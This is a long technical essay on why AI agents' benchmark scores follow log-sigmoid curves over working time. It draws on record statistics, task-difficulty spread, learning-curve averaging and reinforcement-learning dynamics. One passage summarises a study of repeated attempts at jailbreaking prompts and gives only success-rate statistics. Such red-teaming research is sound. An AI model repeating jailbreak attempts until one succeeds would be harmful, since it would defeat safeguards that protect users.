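Logarithmic time also appears in searches where earlier discoveries don't make later ones easier. Suppose an agent makes independent random attempts and keeps the best. The nth attempt beats all earlier ones with probability 1/n, because the best of n attempts is equally likely to be any of them. New records therefore arrive at a rate of 1/t, which is constant per unit of log time.

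*Extremes and Records* (2019) gives the average number of records in N independent attempts as about ln N + 0.58. That is about 6 for the 224 submissions in the gravitational-wave run, but GPT-5.5 made 27 improvements. This doesn't rule out random search, because the five separately scored components could together produce up to about 30 records. The timing of the improvements is stronger evidence against random search. Independent attempts would produce about three quarters of their records in the first 51 submissions, but GPT-5.5's first 11 submissions and the 40 in its signal search produced only 10 of the 27 improvements. Its later search was therefore much more productive than random attempts would be.

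Progress can also follow the logarithm of time when a search meets obstacles of evenly increasing height. Sibani and colleagues describe a random search for the shortest route through a set of cities. The search must sometimes accept a longer route to get out of a dead end, and the waiting time grows exponentially with the extra length. In a small example, separate regions of the search merged at times almost equally spaced on a logarithmic scale.

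These processes explain why the curve runs in the logarithm of time, but not why it levels off. If every record added the same amount, the score would rise in a straight line against ln t. Muth (1986) explained the levelling off in *Search Theory and the Manufacturing Progress Function*, which models why factories' costs fall as they produce more. In the model, workers search at random in a fixed population of methods and adopt a new one if it is cheaper.

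McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, worked out the simplest case, in which each attempt draws a cost uniformly between 0 and 1. After t attempts, the average lowest cost is exactly 1/(1 + t). Taking 1 minus the cost as the score gives

x = t/(1 + t)

This is a log-sigmoid with β = 1 and a midpoint of one attempt, although no attempt builds on any other. As the headroom shrinks, improvements become both less likely and smaller, so the rate of progress is proportional to the headroom squared. The β = 1 law has the same form when time is measured in hours rather than their logarithm.

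Most agents need more than one attempt to reach the midpoint. If only one attempt in ten produces anything that runs, the average score reaches half its ceiling after about 15 attempts. The curve is then no longer an exact sigmoid in log time, but the gap between the score and its ceiling still shrinks as 1/t.

Other values of β are possible. If the share of methods with a cost below c is proportional to c^k near the minimum, the headroom eventually falls as t^(−1/k). McNerney and colleagues extended this to designs in which changing one part also changes d − 1 others, and the designer keeps the change only if the total cost of all d parts falls. The headroom then falls as t^(−1/(kd)). With kd = 3, each doubling of the attempts cuts costs by about 20%, a typical figure for industry.

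In the frontier model, more links between score units make the curve steeper because finished units help the others, whereas in McNerney and colleagues' model, more links make it flatter because every change has side effects. A large software project probably has both kinds of link.

The two models also differ at the beginning of the curve. In the approximate solution of McNerney and colleagues, the early gain is proportional to t whatever the later exponent is, whereas a log-sigmoid has the same exponent β at both ends. The difference is small for Opus 4.8, because its β is close to 1. For GLM-5.1, with a hand-fitted β of 0.39, doubling the time early on would double the score under the approximate solution and raise it by about 31% under the log-sigmoid.

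A fixed population of methods eventually runs out of improvements. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) reports that Muth saw progress level off in data on fixed designs. New knowledge can change the population. In *A Stochastic Model of Applied Research*, Evenson and Kislev (1976) treat applied research as a search in a given distribution and basic research as what shifts that distribution. A new tool could similarly change the population of methods available to an agent.

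Random search also needs some memory. In the model of Yin and colleagues, every attempt has many components, and a person either reuses the best recent version of each or draws a new one at random. People redraw a component less often as its best version improves. With the setting used in the paper's simulations, someone who remembers only the last attempt soon stops improving. Remembering two attempts is enough for lasting progress, and remembering three gives the same long-run rate as remembering them all. So a benefit from keeping earlier work doesn't by itself show that finished parts speed up the rest.

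One more model combines self-reinforcement with a different reason for the 1/t. Yin and colleagues describe an urn of ideas, due to Francesca Tria and colleagues, from which someone draws at random. Every idea drawn goes back with ρ extra copies, and an idea drawn for the first time also brings new ones into the urn, their number set by ν. If ν is smaller than ρ, the number D of different ideas drawn eventually follows

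dD/dt ≈ (ν/ρ)·D/t

This is the early part of the hourly law with β = ν/ρ, but without a ceiling. New ideas lead to more new ideas, but copies of old ones fill up the urn. The 1/t comes from this repetition rather than from harder search, so clearing out the old copies would speed up discovery again. An agent facing a harder search would gain nothing from forgetting what it had tried. Forgetting did help the stalled agents of Tan and colleagues.

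## The same curve from differences among tasks

The frontier model describes one task at a time, but *EdgeBench* fits its law to averages over many tasks. A second theorem gives conditions under which such an average follows a single logistic curve. These conditions require the tasks to be much more alike than they appear to be from the published scores. When tasks differ, their average can follow an S-curve even if no single task does.

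### The many-task theorem

Let x_b be the normalized score on task b. Each task has its own graph of score units, and progress on one task has no effect on the others. A task that meets the conditions of the single-task theorem stays close to its own logistic curve,

ℓ_b(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β_b(u − δ_b)))

Here u is the logarithm of the ratio of time to the benchmark's midpoint, and β_b is the task's steepness. The shift δ_b measures how late the task's midpoint comes relative to the benchmark's. A task that takes twice as long as the benchmark to reach its midpoint has δ_b = ln 2, or about 0.7.

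To get one curve for the whole benchmark, the theorem adds two alignment assumptions:

- Shared midpoint: the average size of δ_b approaches zero as the number of tasks grows.
- Shared speed: the average size of β_b − β approaches zero for some common β.

A logistic curve of steepness 1 never rises faster than 1/4 per unit. The gap between the average of the task curves and a single log-sigmoid is therefore at most

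(1/4)·(U·mean|β_b − β| + β_max·mean|δ_b|)

where U is the largest size of u in the period studied and β_max is an upper limit on the tasks' steepness. If both means vanish, so does the gap.

Adding tasks does not make these assumptions true, because if the tasks come from a population with varied midpoints, the mean size of δ_b settles at the typical spread of that population as designers add tasks. The published scores do vary in this way. Opus 4.8 reached 95% of its 12-hour score on the compiler task by hour 2, but took about five hours to reach half of its 12-hour score on the packing task.

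The theorem also requires nearly every task to be smooth already, because its proof measures each task's distance from its own smooth curve and then averages those distances. It therefore explains less about jagged tasks than *EdgeBench* suggests in saying that averaging removes the jaggedness. If the tasks are jagged and independent, their random variations do cancel out in a large average, but the resulting curve need not be logistic.

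Suppose every task has two equal score units, and the agent starts with one of them. Having the first unit gives the agent a hazard of β/2 for gaining the second, so each task stays at 0.5 for a while and then jumps to 1. The expected growth rate at 0.5 is β/4, matching the logistic equation. Averaged over thousands of such tasks, the score follows a smooth curve, 1 − 0.5·e^(−βτ/2). But the missing share shrinks in proportion to e^(−βτ/2), while on a logistic curve it eventually shrinks in proportion to e^(−βτ). When βτ = 2, the average score is 0.82, compared with 0.88 on the logistic curve.

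### How spread changes the average

Suppose now that every task follows an exact logistic curve with the same β, and only the midpoints differ. The average score x_B then grows at β times the mean of x_b(1 − x_b). Because variance is the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean,

mean of x_b(1 − x_b) = x_B(1 − x_B) − variance of x_b across tasks

The average therefore grows more slowly than a single task would at the same score. For example, two equally large groups of tasks could both have β = 1, with a midpoint of 1 hour for one group and 10 hours for the other. The last column gives a single log-sigmoid with β = 0.8 and a midpoint of 3.2 hours.

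| Hours | Fast group | Slow group | Average | Single log-sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 3.2 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

At 3.2 hours the variance is 0.07, so the average grows at a rate of 0.18 per unit of log time instead of 0.25. The single log-sigmoid stays within about 0.01 of the average throughout. Fitting it would give a steepness of 0.8, although every task has a steepness of 1.

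The two groups are easier to see if each task's curve is steeper. With a tenfold gap between the midpoints and β above about 1.14, growth in log time slows between them and then picks up again. At β = 3, growth at 3.2 hours is less than a quarter of growth at 1 hour. A benchmark with many midpoints in between would smooth out this slowdown.

*EdgeBench* acknowledges that an average of tasks with scattered midpoints need not obey the logistic equation. But it does if, for example, every task has β = 2 and the shifts δ follow a bell-shaped distribution with density proportional to 1/cosh(δ). The average is then an exact log-sigmoid with β = 1, because the variance across tasks is a constant share of x_B(1 − x_B) and so lowers the steepness without changing the form of the equation. A perfect fit to the average would therefore not show that the tasks share a midpoint.

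Differences in speed also make the fitted steepness depend on which hours the data cover. If half the tasks have β = 0.5, half have β = 2 and all share one midpoint, the log-odds of the average score rise with a slope of 1.25 at the midpoint. Far from the midpoint the slope falls towards 0.5, because the slow tasks account for most of the score early on and most of the missing score later.

ByteDance Seed's comparison included a logarithmic curve, which is a straight line in log time. *How averaging individual curves transforms their shape* (2023) proves that averages of logarithmic curves are also logarithmic, whereas averages of exponentials tend to become power functions. The logarithmic formula could therefore describe both single tasks and the whole benchmark, but it fitted the benchmark much worse than the S-curves did.

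### Tasks that jump

At the opposite extreme from the theorem, suppose each task goes straight from 0 to 1 at its own time. Then x_b(1 − x_b) is always zero, and the variance is as large as it can be. The average is the share of tasks finished so far.

This average is a log-sigmoid whenever the logarithms of the finishing times have a logistic distribution. For β = 1 and a midpoint of 4 hours, an agent would finish a quarter of the tasks within 80 minutes, half within 4 hours and three quarters within 12 hours. The steepness measures how close together the finishing times are and doesn't describe how an agent works on a task.

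Psychologists have argued about this problem since at least the 1930s. *Slow or sudden*, a review of how animals learn, quotes Krechevsky's complaint, made in that decade, that only the study of individuals gives valid information about behaviour. According to the review, averaging has hidden how quickly many animals go from novice to expert. *One Giant Leap for Categorizers* describes the same problem in experiments where people and monkeys learn to sort things by a rule. A learner may discover the rule suddenly, but learners discover it at different times, so the average rises gradually. The paper also cites the psychologist William Estes's warning that an infinite variety of individual curves can produce the same mean curve.

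Researchers still average learning curves across people. *Revisiting Hebb* notes that almost every experiment on learning a repeated list shows gradual improvement when the participants are pooled, and that many researchers have concluded from this that each person learns gradually. In an example with 20 subjects from *Improving Accuracy and Temporal Resolution of Learning Curve Estimation*, a conventional moving average run across the breaks between sessions produced a smooth S-curve and hid the effects of the breaks. Machine-learning researchers also average hundreds or thousands of training curves, which *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021) warns can mask the shapes of individual curves.

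### Spread of difficulty

The simplest reason for different finishing times is that some tasks are harder than others. Suppose an agent can do every task whose difficulty is below its current level, and that this level rises with the logarithm of time. Its score is then the share of tasks below that level, and the curve traces the cumulative distribution of task difficulties.

Item response theory, a branch of statistics that exam designers use, puts people and questions on a common scale in this way. In its basic form, the chance of a right answer is a logistic function of ability minus difficulty. Ho and colleagues apply a similar formula to whole benchmarks, with a slope that is steeper when the tasks vary less in difficulty. They fix the slope for WinoGrande at 1, so a model has to gain 4.4 units of ability to climb from 10% to 90%. At the frontier's pace of 0.55 units a year, that takes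 eight years, compared with two for a benchmark with a slope of 4.

The slope also depends on how reliably a model answers questions of a given difficulty. If both effects follow normal distributions, their variances add. For example, if each question's curve has a standard deviation of 3 and the difficulties have a standard deviation of 4, the benchmark's curve has a standard deviation of 5. Equally difficult questions would produce the same benchmark curve if each question's curve had a standard deviation of 5.

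If the difficulties are normally distributed in log time, the score follows a probit curve, the running total of the bell curve. This would happen if each task's difficulty were the product of many independent factors, because the logarithm of a product is a sum, and sums of many independent terms tend towards a normal distribution. A logistic distribution gives the log-sigmoid instead. The two distributions are very similar, but the logistic has heavier tails.

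In 1944 the statistician Joseph Berkson brought the logistic curve into biological assay, in which researchers give groups of animals different doses of a poison and record what share of each group dies. Berkson (1946), in *Approximation of Chi-Square by Probits and by Logits*, observed that the resulting S-curve can be read as either a cumulative normal or a logistic, since both give nearly straight lines against the logarithm of the dose after the right transformation. The usual explanation for the curve is that each animal has its own tolerance and dies if the dose exceeds it. The logistic formula here is the log-sigmoid law with dose in place of time, even though one animal's death does not make another's more likely.

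*The Normal Cumulative Distribution Function and the Logistic Ogive* gives 1.7 as the scaling factor that brings the two curves closest together. With that factor, they never differ by as much as one percentage point, and their relative difference is large only in the tails. At three standard deviations above the middle, the normal curve leaves 0.13% of tasks unfinished and the logistic leaves 0.6%. On a benchmark of 134 all-or-nothing tasks, those shares amount to 0.2 and 0.8 of a task, and a small change in the fitted ceiling would hide the difference.

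### Independent attempts

Difficulty can also determine how likely an agent is to succeed in a given hour, rather than the exact time it succeeds. Suppose each score unit has its own hazard λ, which stays constant over time, and finished units don't help with the missing ones. A unit with hazard λ is still missing after t hours with probability e^(−λt), so the missing share is the average of e^(−λt) over all units.

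Now let the hazards have an exponential distribution with mean 1/t_mid. Low hazards are then the most common, and high ones become steadily rarer. The missing share is

1 − x = ∫ t_mid·e^(−λ·t_mid)·e^(−λt) dλ = t_mid / (t + t_mid)

with the integral running from zero to infinity. Therefore

x = t / (t + t_mid)

This is exactly the log-sigmoid law with β = 1, which is close to the value estimated for Opus 4.8. Deriving it requires no graph, feedback or special clock.

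Each unit's hazard is constant, but the average hazard of the unfinished units is 1/(t + t_mid) per hour, which falls over time because the easy units are finished first. Multiplying by t gives the hazard per unit of log time, t/(t + t_mid), which equals x. A plot of that hazard against x is therefore a straight line through the origin, as it would be if every finished unit helped the others equally.

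Murre and Chessa (2011), in *Power laws of learning and forgetting*, derived a more general version for people who learn at different speeds. If each person's error rate falls exponentially and the learning rates have a gamma distribution with shape a and scale b, the average error rate is (1 + bt)^(−a). An exponential distribution of rates is the case a = 1. No other distribution of rates gives exactly this curve, because the average is the distribution's Laplace transform, and different distributions have different Laplace transforms. But very different distributions can produce similar averages. For example, when the rates are spread evenly between zero and b, the average error rate soon approaches 1/(bt).

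Their result bears on psychologists' disagreement over exponential and power functions. *On the time course of short-term forgetting* summarises a reanalysis by Heathcote and colleagues of 40 data sets from 475 people. The exponential described learning better in more than 80% of individual cases, but averaging biased the comparison towards the power function. The paper's own data on the sense of balance showed the same pattern. For individuals, the power function's error was on average 31% larger than the exponential's, but the two errors were almost equal when a single curve was fitted to all 921 data points.

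Language models provide more direct evidence. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) studied repeated independent attempts at 128 mathematics problems and 159 jailbreaking prompts, which try to make a model produce harmful output. For each problem or prompt, the chance that every attempt had failed fell exponentially with the number of attempts, k. For most models, the average of this chance across all problems or prompts eventually fell as a power law, k^(−b).

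They proved that this happens only if the density of single-attempt success rates p behaves like p^(b−1) near zero. The hardest problems therefore determine the upper tail. For example, if success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average failure rate after k attempts is exactly 1/(k + 1), which is again a log-sigmoid with β = 1. For one model, Llama 3 8B Instruction Tuned, repeated attempts eventually succeeded on every prompt. It therefore had no tail of very hard prompts, and its average failure rate fell faster than any power law.

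No information passed between these attempts, so self-reinforcing progress cannot have produced the power law. The results show that real benchmarks can contain the necessary spread of difficulty, but not that long agent runs work the same way.

Novikov (2026), in *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems*, reaches a similar conclusion by modelling a learner who encounters situations at random and masters each one the first time. If all situations are equally common, the learner's success rate follows an exponential curve. If the kth most common situation occurs with probability proportional to 1/k², the failure rate falls as t^(−1/2). The same model gives a logistic curve if all situations are equally common but the chance of mastering a new one grows with the share already mastered. Novikov concludes that the shape of a learning curve mainly reflects the environment and reveals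 little about how the learner works internally. This is slightly overstated, since the logistic case depends on the learner, but one can't tell from the curve alone which case applies.

### Other steepnesses and the Weibull curve

Most of the models in *EdgeBench* have a fitted steepness below 1. To see whether independent attempts can produce that too, start with a general identity:

1/(1 + z) = ∫ e^(−w)·e^(−wz) dw

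With z = (t/t_mid)^β, the left side is the missing share of a log-sigmoid, and the right side is an average of the curves e^(−w(t/t_mid)^β), with w exponentially distributed. When β is below 1, each of these curves is itself an average of ordinary exponentials e^(−λt), by a standard result on positive stable distributions. Units with constant hazards can therefore produce the whole curve if their hazards follow a Mittag-Leffler distribution.

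This distribution is much wider than the exponential. The table gives the shares of units that are very easy (hazard above 100/t_mid) and very hard (hazard below 0.01/t_mid).

| Steepness | Very easy units | Very hard units |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Practically none | 1% |
| 0.5 | 6% | 10% |

For β = 0.5 and a midpoint of 4 hours, the very easy units would take less than two and a half minutes each on average, and the very hard ones more than 16 days. The easy extreme is plausible for agents that start with much of what they need. The hard extreme is difficult to check, because a 12-hour run can't distinguish a unit that would take 16 days from one that is out of reach.

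No mixture of constant hazards gives a steepness β above 1. A unit with hazard λ contributes λ·e^(−λt) to the expected hourly gain, which falls from the start for every λ. The average curve is therefore steepest at the start, whereas a log-sigmoid with β > 1 gets steeper at first. A steepness clearly above 1 would rule out constant hazards, but the estimate for Opus 4.8 is too close to 1 to do so.

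Even then, finished units need not be helping the others. The curves e^(−w(t/t_mid)^β) in the identity above are Weibull curves, which work for any positive β. In the usual notation, a Weibull curve is

x = 1 − e^(−(t/s)^β)

where s sets the time scale. The hazard is proportional to t^(β−1), whatever the agent has achieved. With β = 1 it is constant, as in repeated guessing. With β > 1 it rises, for instance because an agent spends its first hour reading documentation, or because each unit takes two successive steps. Thus a log-sigmoid of any steepness is exactly what one gets from Weibull units that differ in difficulty by an exponentially distributed factor.

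### Loss, speed and the scoring scale

A score can also follow an S-curve because of how it depends on an underlying quantity that improves steadily. For language models in training, this quantity is the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token (a word or part of one). Researchers have found that the part of the loss that training can remove falls as a power of training compute, L = A·C^(−α).

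Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, turn this into a benchmark score in three steps:

1. The loss is roughly the negative logarithm of the chance of getting a token right, so that chance is e^(−L).
2. If a question needs T tokens and errors are independent, the chance of getting all of them right is e^(−LT).
3. Putting in the power law gives a score of x = exp(−A·T·C^(−α)).

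As a function of the logarithm of compute, this is a Gompertz curve. Differentiating it gives

dx/d(ln C) = α·x·ln(1/x)

The factor x appears even though the model in the derivation never uses one right answer to get another. Longer answers move the curve to the right without changing its steepness or shape. Near the top of the curve, the missing share is about A·T·C^(−α), so it shrinks as a power of compute, as on a log-sigmoid with β = α.

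With realistic numbers, the curve rises slowly. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) uses α = 0.155, which means that climbing from 10% to 90% takes about 440 million times as much compute. They estimate that the compute used in the largest training runs grew fivefold a year, and that better algorithms multiplied its effect by another 2.8 a year. At those rates, the climb would take about seven and a half years, but Ho and colleagues observe that most benchmarks saturate within years or even months. So the derivation explains how the S-shape can arise better than it explains the speed. Errors on the tokens that decide an answer may fall faster than the average loss, and errors within an answer are unlikely to be independent.

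Gundlach and colleagues fit benchmark scores directly as an S-curve of the loss and raise that curve to a power for tasks that need several right answers. If a task needs five, a model must get each one right 87% of the time to complete the task half the time. Success on such tasks therefore rises later, and earlier successes do not contribute to the rise.

The scoring scale can have the same effect on a single agent's work. Novikov points out that an exponential improvement in the time an action takes becomes a logistic curve if researchers plot speed, the reciprocal of time. The same trick produces the log-sigmoid. Suppose a program takes 100 seconds and the best possible version takes 10, and the agent removes the excess as a power of its working time, so that later on the excess is 10·(t_mid/t)^β seconds. The speed as a share of the best possible is then

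10 / (10 + 10·(t_mid/t)^β) = 1 / (1 + (t_mid/t)^β)

A benchmark that scored the program by run time would show a power law with steadily diminishing returns, while one that scored it by speed would show the log-sigmoid law.

### Why *EdgeBench* prefers its own mechanism

*EdgeBench* cites Berkson on how close the logistic and probit curves are, and rejects the probit because experience depends on the path an agent takes and isn't a product of many independent factors. That may be right about work within a task, but it doesn't apply to differences between tasks. A set of 134 tasks from six fields will vary in difficulty however agents learn. The spread of difficulties doesn't have to be normal, and a logistic spread produces the log-sigmoid exactly, so rejecting the probit doesn't rule out differences in difficulty as the explanation.

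*EdgeBench* itself uses that explanation for the way benchmark scores rise with pretraining, where earlier studies had also found log-sigmoid curves. It attributes the curves' shape to difficulty thresholds in the tasks and scoring criteria. The paper doesn't explain why the same thresholds should matter less when scores are plotted against an agent's working time.

A single Weibull curve is the baseline for independent attempts at equally difficult tasks. If difficulty varies, the baseline becomes a mixture of Weibull curves, and if the differences are exponentially distributed, that mixture is the log-sigmoid. The log-sigmoid's slightly better fit, which *EdgeBench* also counts against repeated attempts, is therefore not evidence against them.

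The steady improvement in fit as more tasks are averaged doesn't distinguish between the accounts in this section either, because they all predict it. Averaging removes the jumps on single tasks whether the underlying smooth curve comes from feedback or from a spread of task difficulties.

This leaves the restart experiment, in which one continuous run beat several short ones with the same total time. That result rules out the idea that each run is a single random draw that decides the whole task. But a continuous run would also win if the score units were independent, because the agent would keep every unit it found, whereas with restarts it would lose them each time and only the best short run would count. With exponentially distributed hazards and a midpoint of 2 hours, an agent would have 86% of the units after 12 continuous hours. Each two-hour run would collect about 50%, and with 200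 units the best of six would be only a few points higher.

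## Logistic growth in the training of models

The frontier model depends on the assumption that an agent's finished work speeds up the rest of a task. In training, engineers write the rule that updates a model's weights, so for simple models we can derive from it whether progress speeds up further progress. In some cases the result is exactly the logistic equation, and in others it is a related equation whose curve has a much longer tail.

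### Two layers that amplify each other

The idea goes back to research on deep linear networks, which multiply their input by several layers of weights without the nonlinear steps that neural networks normally have between layers. Saxe and colleagues (2013) worked out the full course of learning in such networks in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*.

Suppose a two-layer network has to learn one feature, a link of strength s between an input and an output. The first layer multiplies the input by a weight a and the second multiplies the result by b, so the strength learned so far is u = ab. Gradient descent moves each weight in the direction that lowers the squared error, (s − ab)²/2. In suitable units of time,

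da/dt = b(s − ab) and db/dt = a(s − ab)

Each weight's speed depends on the other weight, because a change in a reaches the output only after multiplication by b. If the two weights start out equal and positive, they stay equal, and the strength grows at the rate

du/dt = a·db/dt + b·da/dt = 2u(s − u)

This is the logistic equation with ceiling s. Growth starts slowly because the effect of changing one weight is proportional to the other weight. Raising one weight by 0.01 raises the output by 0.001 when both weights are 0.1, and by 0.007 when both are 0.7. A single layer has only one weight, which follows da/dt = s − a and so grows fastest at the start.

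The model also learns stronger features sooner. From a starting strength of 0.001, a feature with s = 1 reaches half its ceiling after 3.5 units of time, and one with s = 0.5 does so after 6.2.

Growth is exactly logistic only when the network has two layers. With L equal layers, the same calculation gives du/dt = L·u^(2 − 2/L)·(s − u). For three layers, the inflection point rises from 0.5 to 0.57 of the ceiling s.

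It also needs weights of equal size. Gradient descent keeps the difference a² − b² constant. If λ is that difference, then

du/dt = √(λ² + 4u²)·(s − u)

With λ = 0 this is the logistic equation again. But if the first weight starts at 3 and the second at 0, then λ = 9, and the square root only rises from 9 to 9.2 as u goes from 0 to 1, so the network learns along a plain exponential. *From Lazy to Rich* (2024) gives an exact solution for whole networks, with S-curves at λ = 0 and exponentials in other limits. The starting weights can therefore determine whether growth is self-reinforcing, even when the network, data and update rule are the same.

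Real networks start from random weights, and their features compete. Saxe and colleagues found that the formula still approximated linear networks of this kind reasonably well. It also worked for nonlinear networks on the task they tried, though they warned that this probably depends on the problem.

### Many skills at once

*An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (Nam et al., 2024) builds on these equations to model a network that learns many skills. In its test problem, multitask sparse parity, each skill is telling whether a few particular input bits contain an odd or even number of ones. The strength of skill k is the product of two parameters, a_k·b_k, and follows its own S-curve. It levels off after a time proportional to 1/λ_k, where λ_k (unrelated to the λ above) measures how strongly the training data link the skill to the right output. When λ_k is small, the skill's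 strength stays near zero for a long time and then rises quite suddenly.

The total score grows differently from the individual skills. Suppose that both λ_k and skill k's share of the score are proportional to 1/k². After time t, the network has learned roughly the √t strongest skills, and the missing share of the score is proportional to 1/√t. The exponent is the same in the version of Novikov's model where the learner masters each situation at the first encounter, if the frequencies of situations are equally skewed, even though learning in that version is not self-reinforcing. The self-reinforcement within each skill is therefore almost undetectable in the total score.

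### Choosing between two strategies

Reinforcement learning can be self-reinforcing for a simpler reason: a model learns only from the attempts it makes. Suppose a model can try either of two strategies on a problem, and the better one earns Δ more reward on average. The model picks the better one with probability p, and training adjusts a parameter θ, the log-odds of p.

The plain policy gradient changes θ in proportion to its effect on the expected reward. Each unit of p is worth Δ, and each unit of θ changes p by p(1 − p). Therefore

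dθ/dt = Δ·p(1 − p)

dp/dt = p(1 − p)·dθ/dt = Δ·[p(1 − p)]²

The natural gradient measures the size of a step by how much the model's choices change, not by how much θ changes. Here this amounts to dividing the update by p(1 − p), which leaves

dp/dt = Δ·p(1 − p)

This is the logistic equation, which biologists know as a case of the replicator equation, in which a type's share of the population grows in proportion to how far its fitness exceeds the average. Here the better strategy's reward exceeds the model's average by Δ(1 − p), so the replicator equation gives the same formula. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) treats evolutionary dynamics more generally as the limit of learning with very small steps.

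Many methods for training language models also divide rewards by their standard deviation. If the better strategy always succeeds and the other always fails, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), so the growth rate is [p(1 − p)]^(3/2). Thurstone's learning function has the same form.

The table gives the time each rule takes to climb from p = 50% when Δ = 1.

| Update rule | Growth rate | To 90% | To 99% | To 99.9% | Missing share, much later |
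|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural gradient | p(1 − p) | 2.2 | 4.6 | 6.9 | e^(−t) |
| Divided by standard deviation | [p(1 − p)]^(3/2) | 5.3 | 20 | 63 | 4/t² |
| Plain policy gradient | [p(1 − p)]² | 13 | 108 | 1,013 | 1/t |

All three curves are symmetrical, so climbing from 1% to 50% takes as long as climbing from 50% to 99%. They differ most at the ends, where one strategy is rare.

The factor p is real self-reinforcement here. If someone raised p from 1% to 10%, for example by training the model on worked solutions, the plain policy gradient would then increase p 83 times as fast as before, and the natural gradient 9 times as fast.

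The last column is also relevant to the choice between training time and its logarithm as the time variable. The plain policy gradient has the same tail as a log-sigmoid with β = 1, and dividing by the standard deviation gives the same tail as one with β = 2, although both equations use ordinary training time.

In practice, the standard deviation is estimated from a small group of attempts at each problem, such as the 16 that Khatri and colleagues sampled. Once the model fails less than about once in 16 attempts, most groups contain no failures, and the model learns nothing from them. The failure rate then falls as 1/t again, though progress is about four times as fast as without dividing by the standard deviation.

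Khatri and colleagues also compared dividing by the standard deviation for each problem, dividing by the standard deviation for the whole batch, and not dividing at all. All three performed similarly, which is surprising given the table. One possible reason is that their optimizer, AdamW, rescales each parameter's updates by their recent size. If θ were the only parameter, it would change at a roughly constant speed however the rewards were scaled, and p would grow logistically.

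### From strategies to scaling laws

Cheng and colleagues extend the two-strategy calculation to a model that first picks one of many reasoning strategies and then carries it out. In their theory, the model eventually stops getting better at carrying out strategies, and only its choice of strategy still improves. They assume that at that point all valid strategies are equally likely, and likewise all invalid ones, and that the penalty for drifting from the original model is very small. The total probability p of choosing a valid strategy then grows at a rate proportional to [p(1 − p)]².

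Solving this equation gives the compute needed to get from a starting value p_0 to p, apart from a constant:

C = H(p) − H(p_0), where H(p) = odds − 1/odds + 2·ln(odds)

Cheng and colleagues prove that a log-sigmoid and a straight line against log compute both approximate this curve over a limited range, with an error that shrinks as the square of the range's width. They put the error below 1% for ranges up to 30 percentage points wide, but the bounds in their appendix are looser near the ceiling. As p climbs from 65% to 95%, the error is guaranteed only to stay within 4.9% for the log-sigmoid and 1.75% for the straight line.

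The approximation holds only locally because the steepness keeps changing. Steepness here is how much the log-odds of the share of the possible gain already made rise per unit of log compute. For a model that starts at p_0 = 10%, the formula for C gives a steepness of 1 at the start, almost 4 when p is around 60%, and 1 again near the ceiling. A true log-sigmoid would have constant steepness, but here a fitted value partly reflects which stretch of the run the researchers used.

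The theory also covers problems the model wasn't trained on. If a test problem resembles the training problem to a degree c, the log-odds of a valid strategy change c times as much on the test problem as on the training problem. With c = 0.5, for example, training that multiplies the odds by 100 on the training problem multiplies them by 10 on the test problem. A c below 1 therefore makes the test problem's logistic curve less steep, and a benchmark whose problems have different values of c combines curves of different steepness.

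There is some direct evidence that training shifts a model's choice of strategy. Cheng and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each of 240 questions from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model before and after reinforcement learning, and used another language model to classify the strategies. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, and on one programming question it fell from three to one. But 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the original model's 16 answers to the same question. These strategies may have been rare in the original model rather than new, and 16 samples are too few to tell.

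### How well the curves fit

The largest set of training curves comes from Khatri and colleagues, who used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. For their longest run, which trained an 8-billion-parameter model, they fitted a log-sigmoid to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and predicted the next 50,000. The fit gave a ceiling of 0.645, and the model's success rate levelled off near 0.65. A power law fitted to the same data gave a ceiling of 1.0, or 0.74 when the fit began later. They also fitted a larger model's first 16,000 GPU-hours and successfully predicted its scores up to 45,000.

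Doubling the compute was a less demanding test than it sounds. The fitted curve has a midpoint of about 10,900 GPU-hours and a steepness of 1.70, so the model had made 93% of its eventual gain at 50,000 GPU-hours and 98% at 100,000. The predicted rise in the success rate was therefore at most 0.03, while fitted ceilings varied by up to 0.015 in either direction across three repeated runs. The test did show that the model was close to its ceiling, which the power law had not predicted.

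Across the larger runs, the fitted steepness ranged from 1.09 to 2.44. A single run gave 2.05 for mathematics and 1.09 for programming, so the training method alone doesn't determine the steepness.

Cheng and colleagues fitted both a log-sigmoid and a straight line in log compute to the first 200 steps of two training runs, then continued the runs to step 350, by which point they had used almost twice the compute. Both laws had an average R² above 0.99, apparently for the averaged scores, because the log-sigmoid's R² on single benchmarks ranged from 0.86 to 0.99. Predictions were reliable for mathematics and for the average score, but less so for programming and planning. The mathematics-only run stayed closer to the straight line. The run that also included programming levelled off, and the log-sigmoid predicted its later scores better.

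Some of the ceilings were arbitrary. For example, the log-sigmoid fitted to LiveCodeBench, a programming test, for the mathematics run had a ceiling of 100% and a midpoint beyond a million GPU-hours.

In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on human chess games, then on chess puzzles by reinforcement learning. Most runs ended well before scores levelled off, so instead of estimating a ceiling they used a straight line, derived as a first approximation to the log-sigmoid, in which each tenfold increase in compute adds a fixed amount to the score. That amount was larger for models trained on more chess games beforehand. The strategy model predicts a similar effect, because a model that already finds good moves fairly often has more successes to learn from. But reinforcement learning also strengthened some wrong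 moves on hard puzzles, which the two-strategy equation cannot represent.

### Models that train on their own output

In self-play, a model also helps create its own training problems. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to prove 3,323 theorems in Lean. One copy, the Solver, attempts the theorems. A second copy, the Conjecturer, writes easier problems related to the unsolved ones, and a third, the Guide, scores these problems for relevance and clarity. The Conjecturer earns rewards for problems that the Solver solves only sometimes, so the problems can get harder as the Solver improves.

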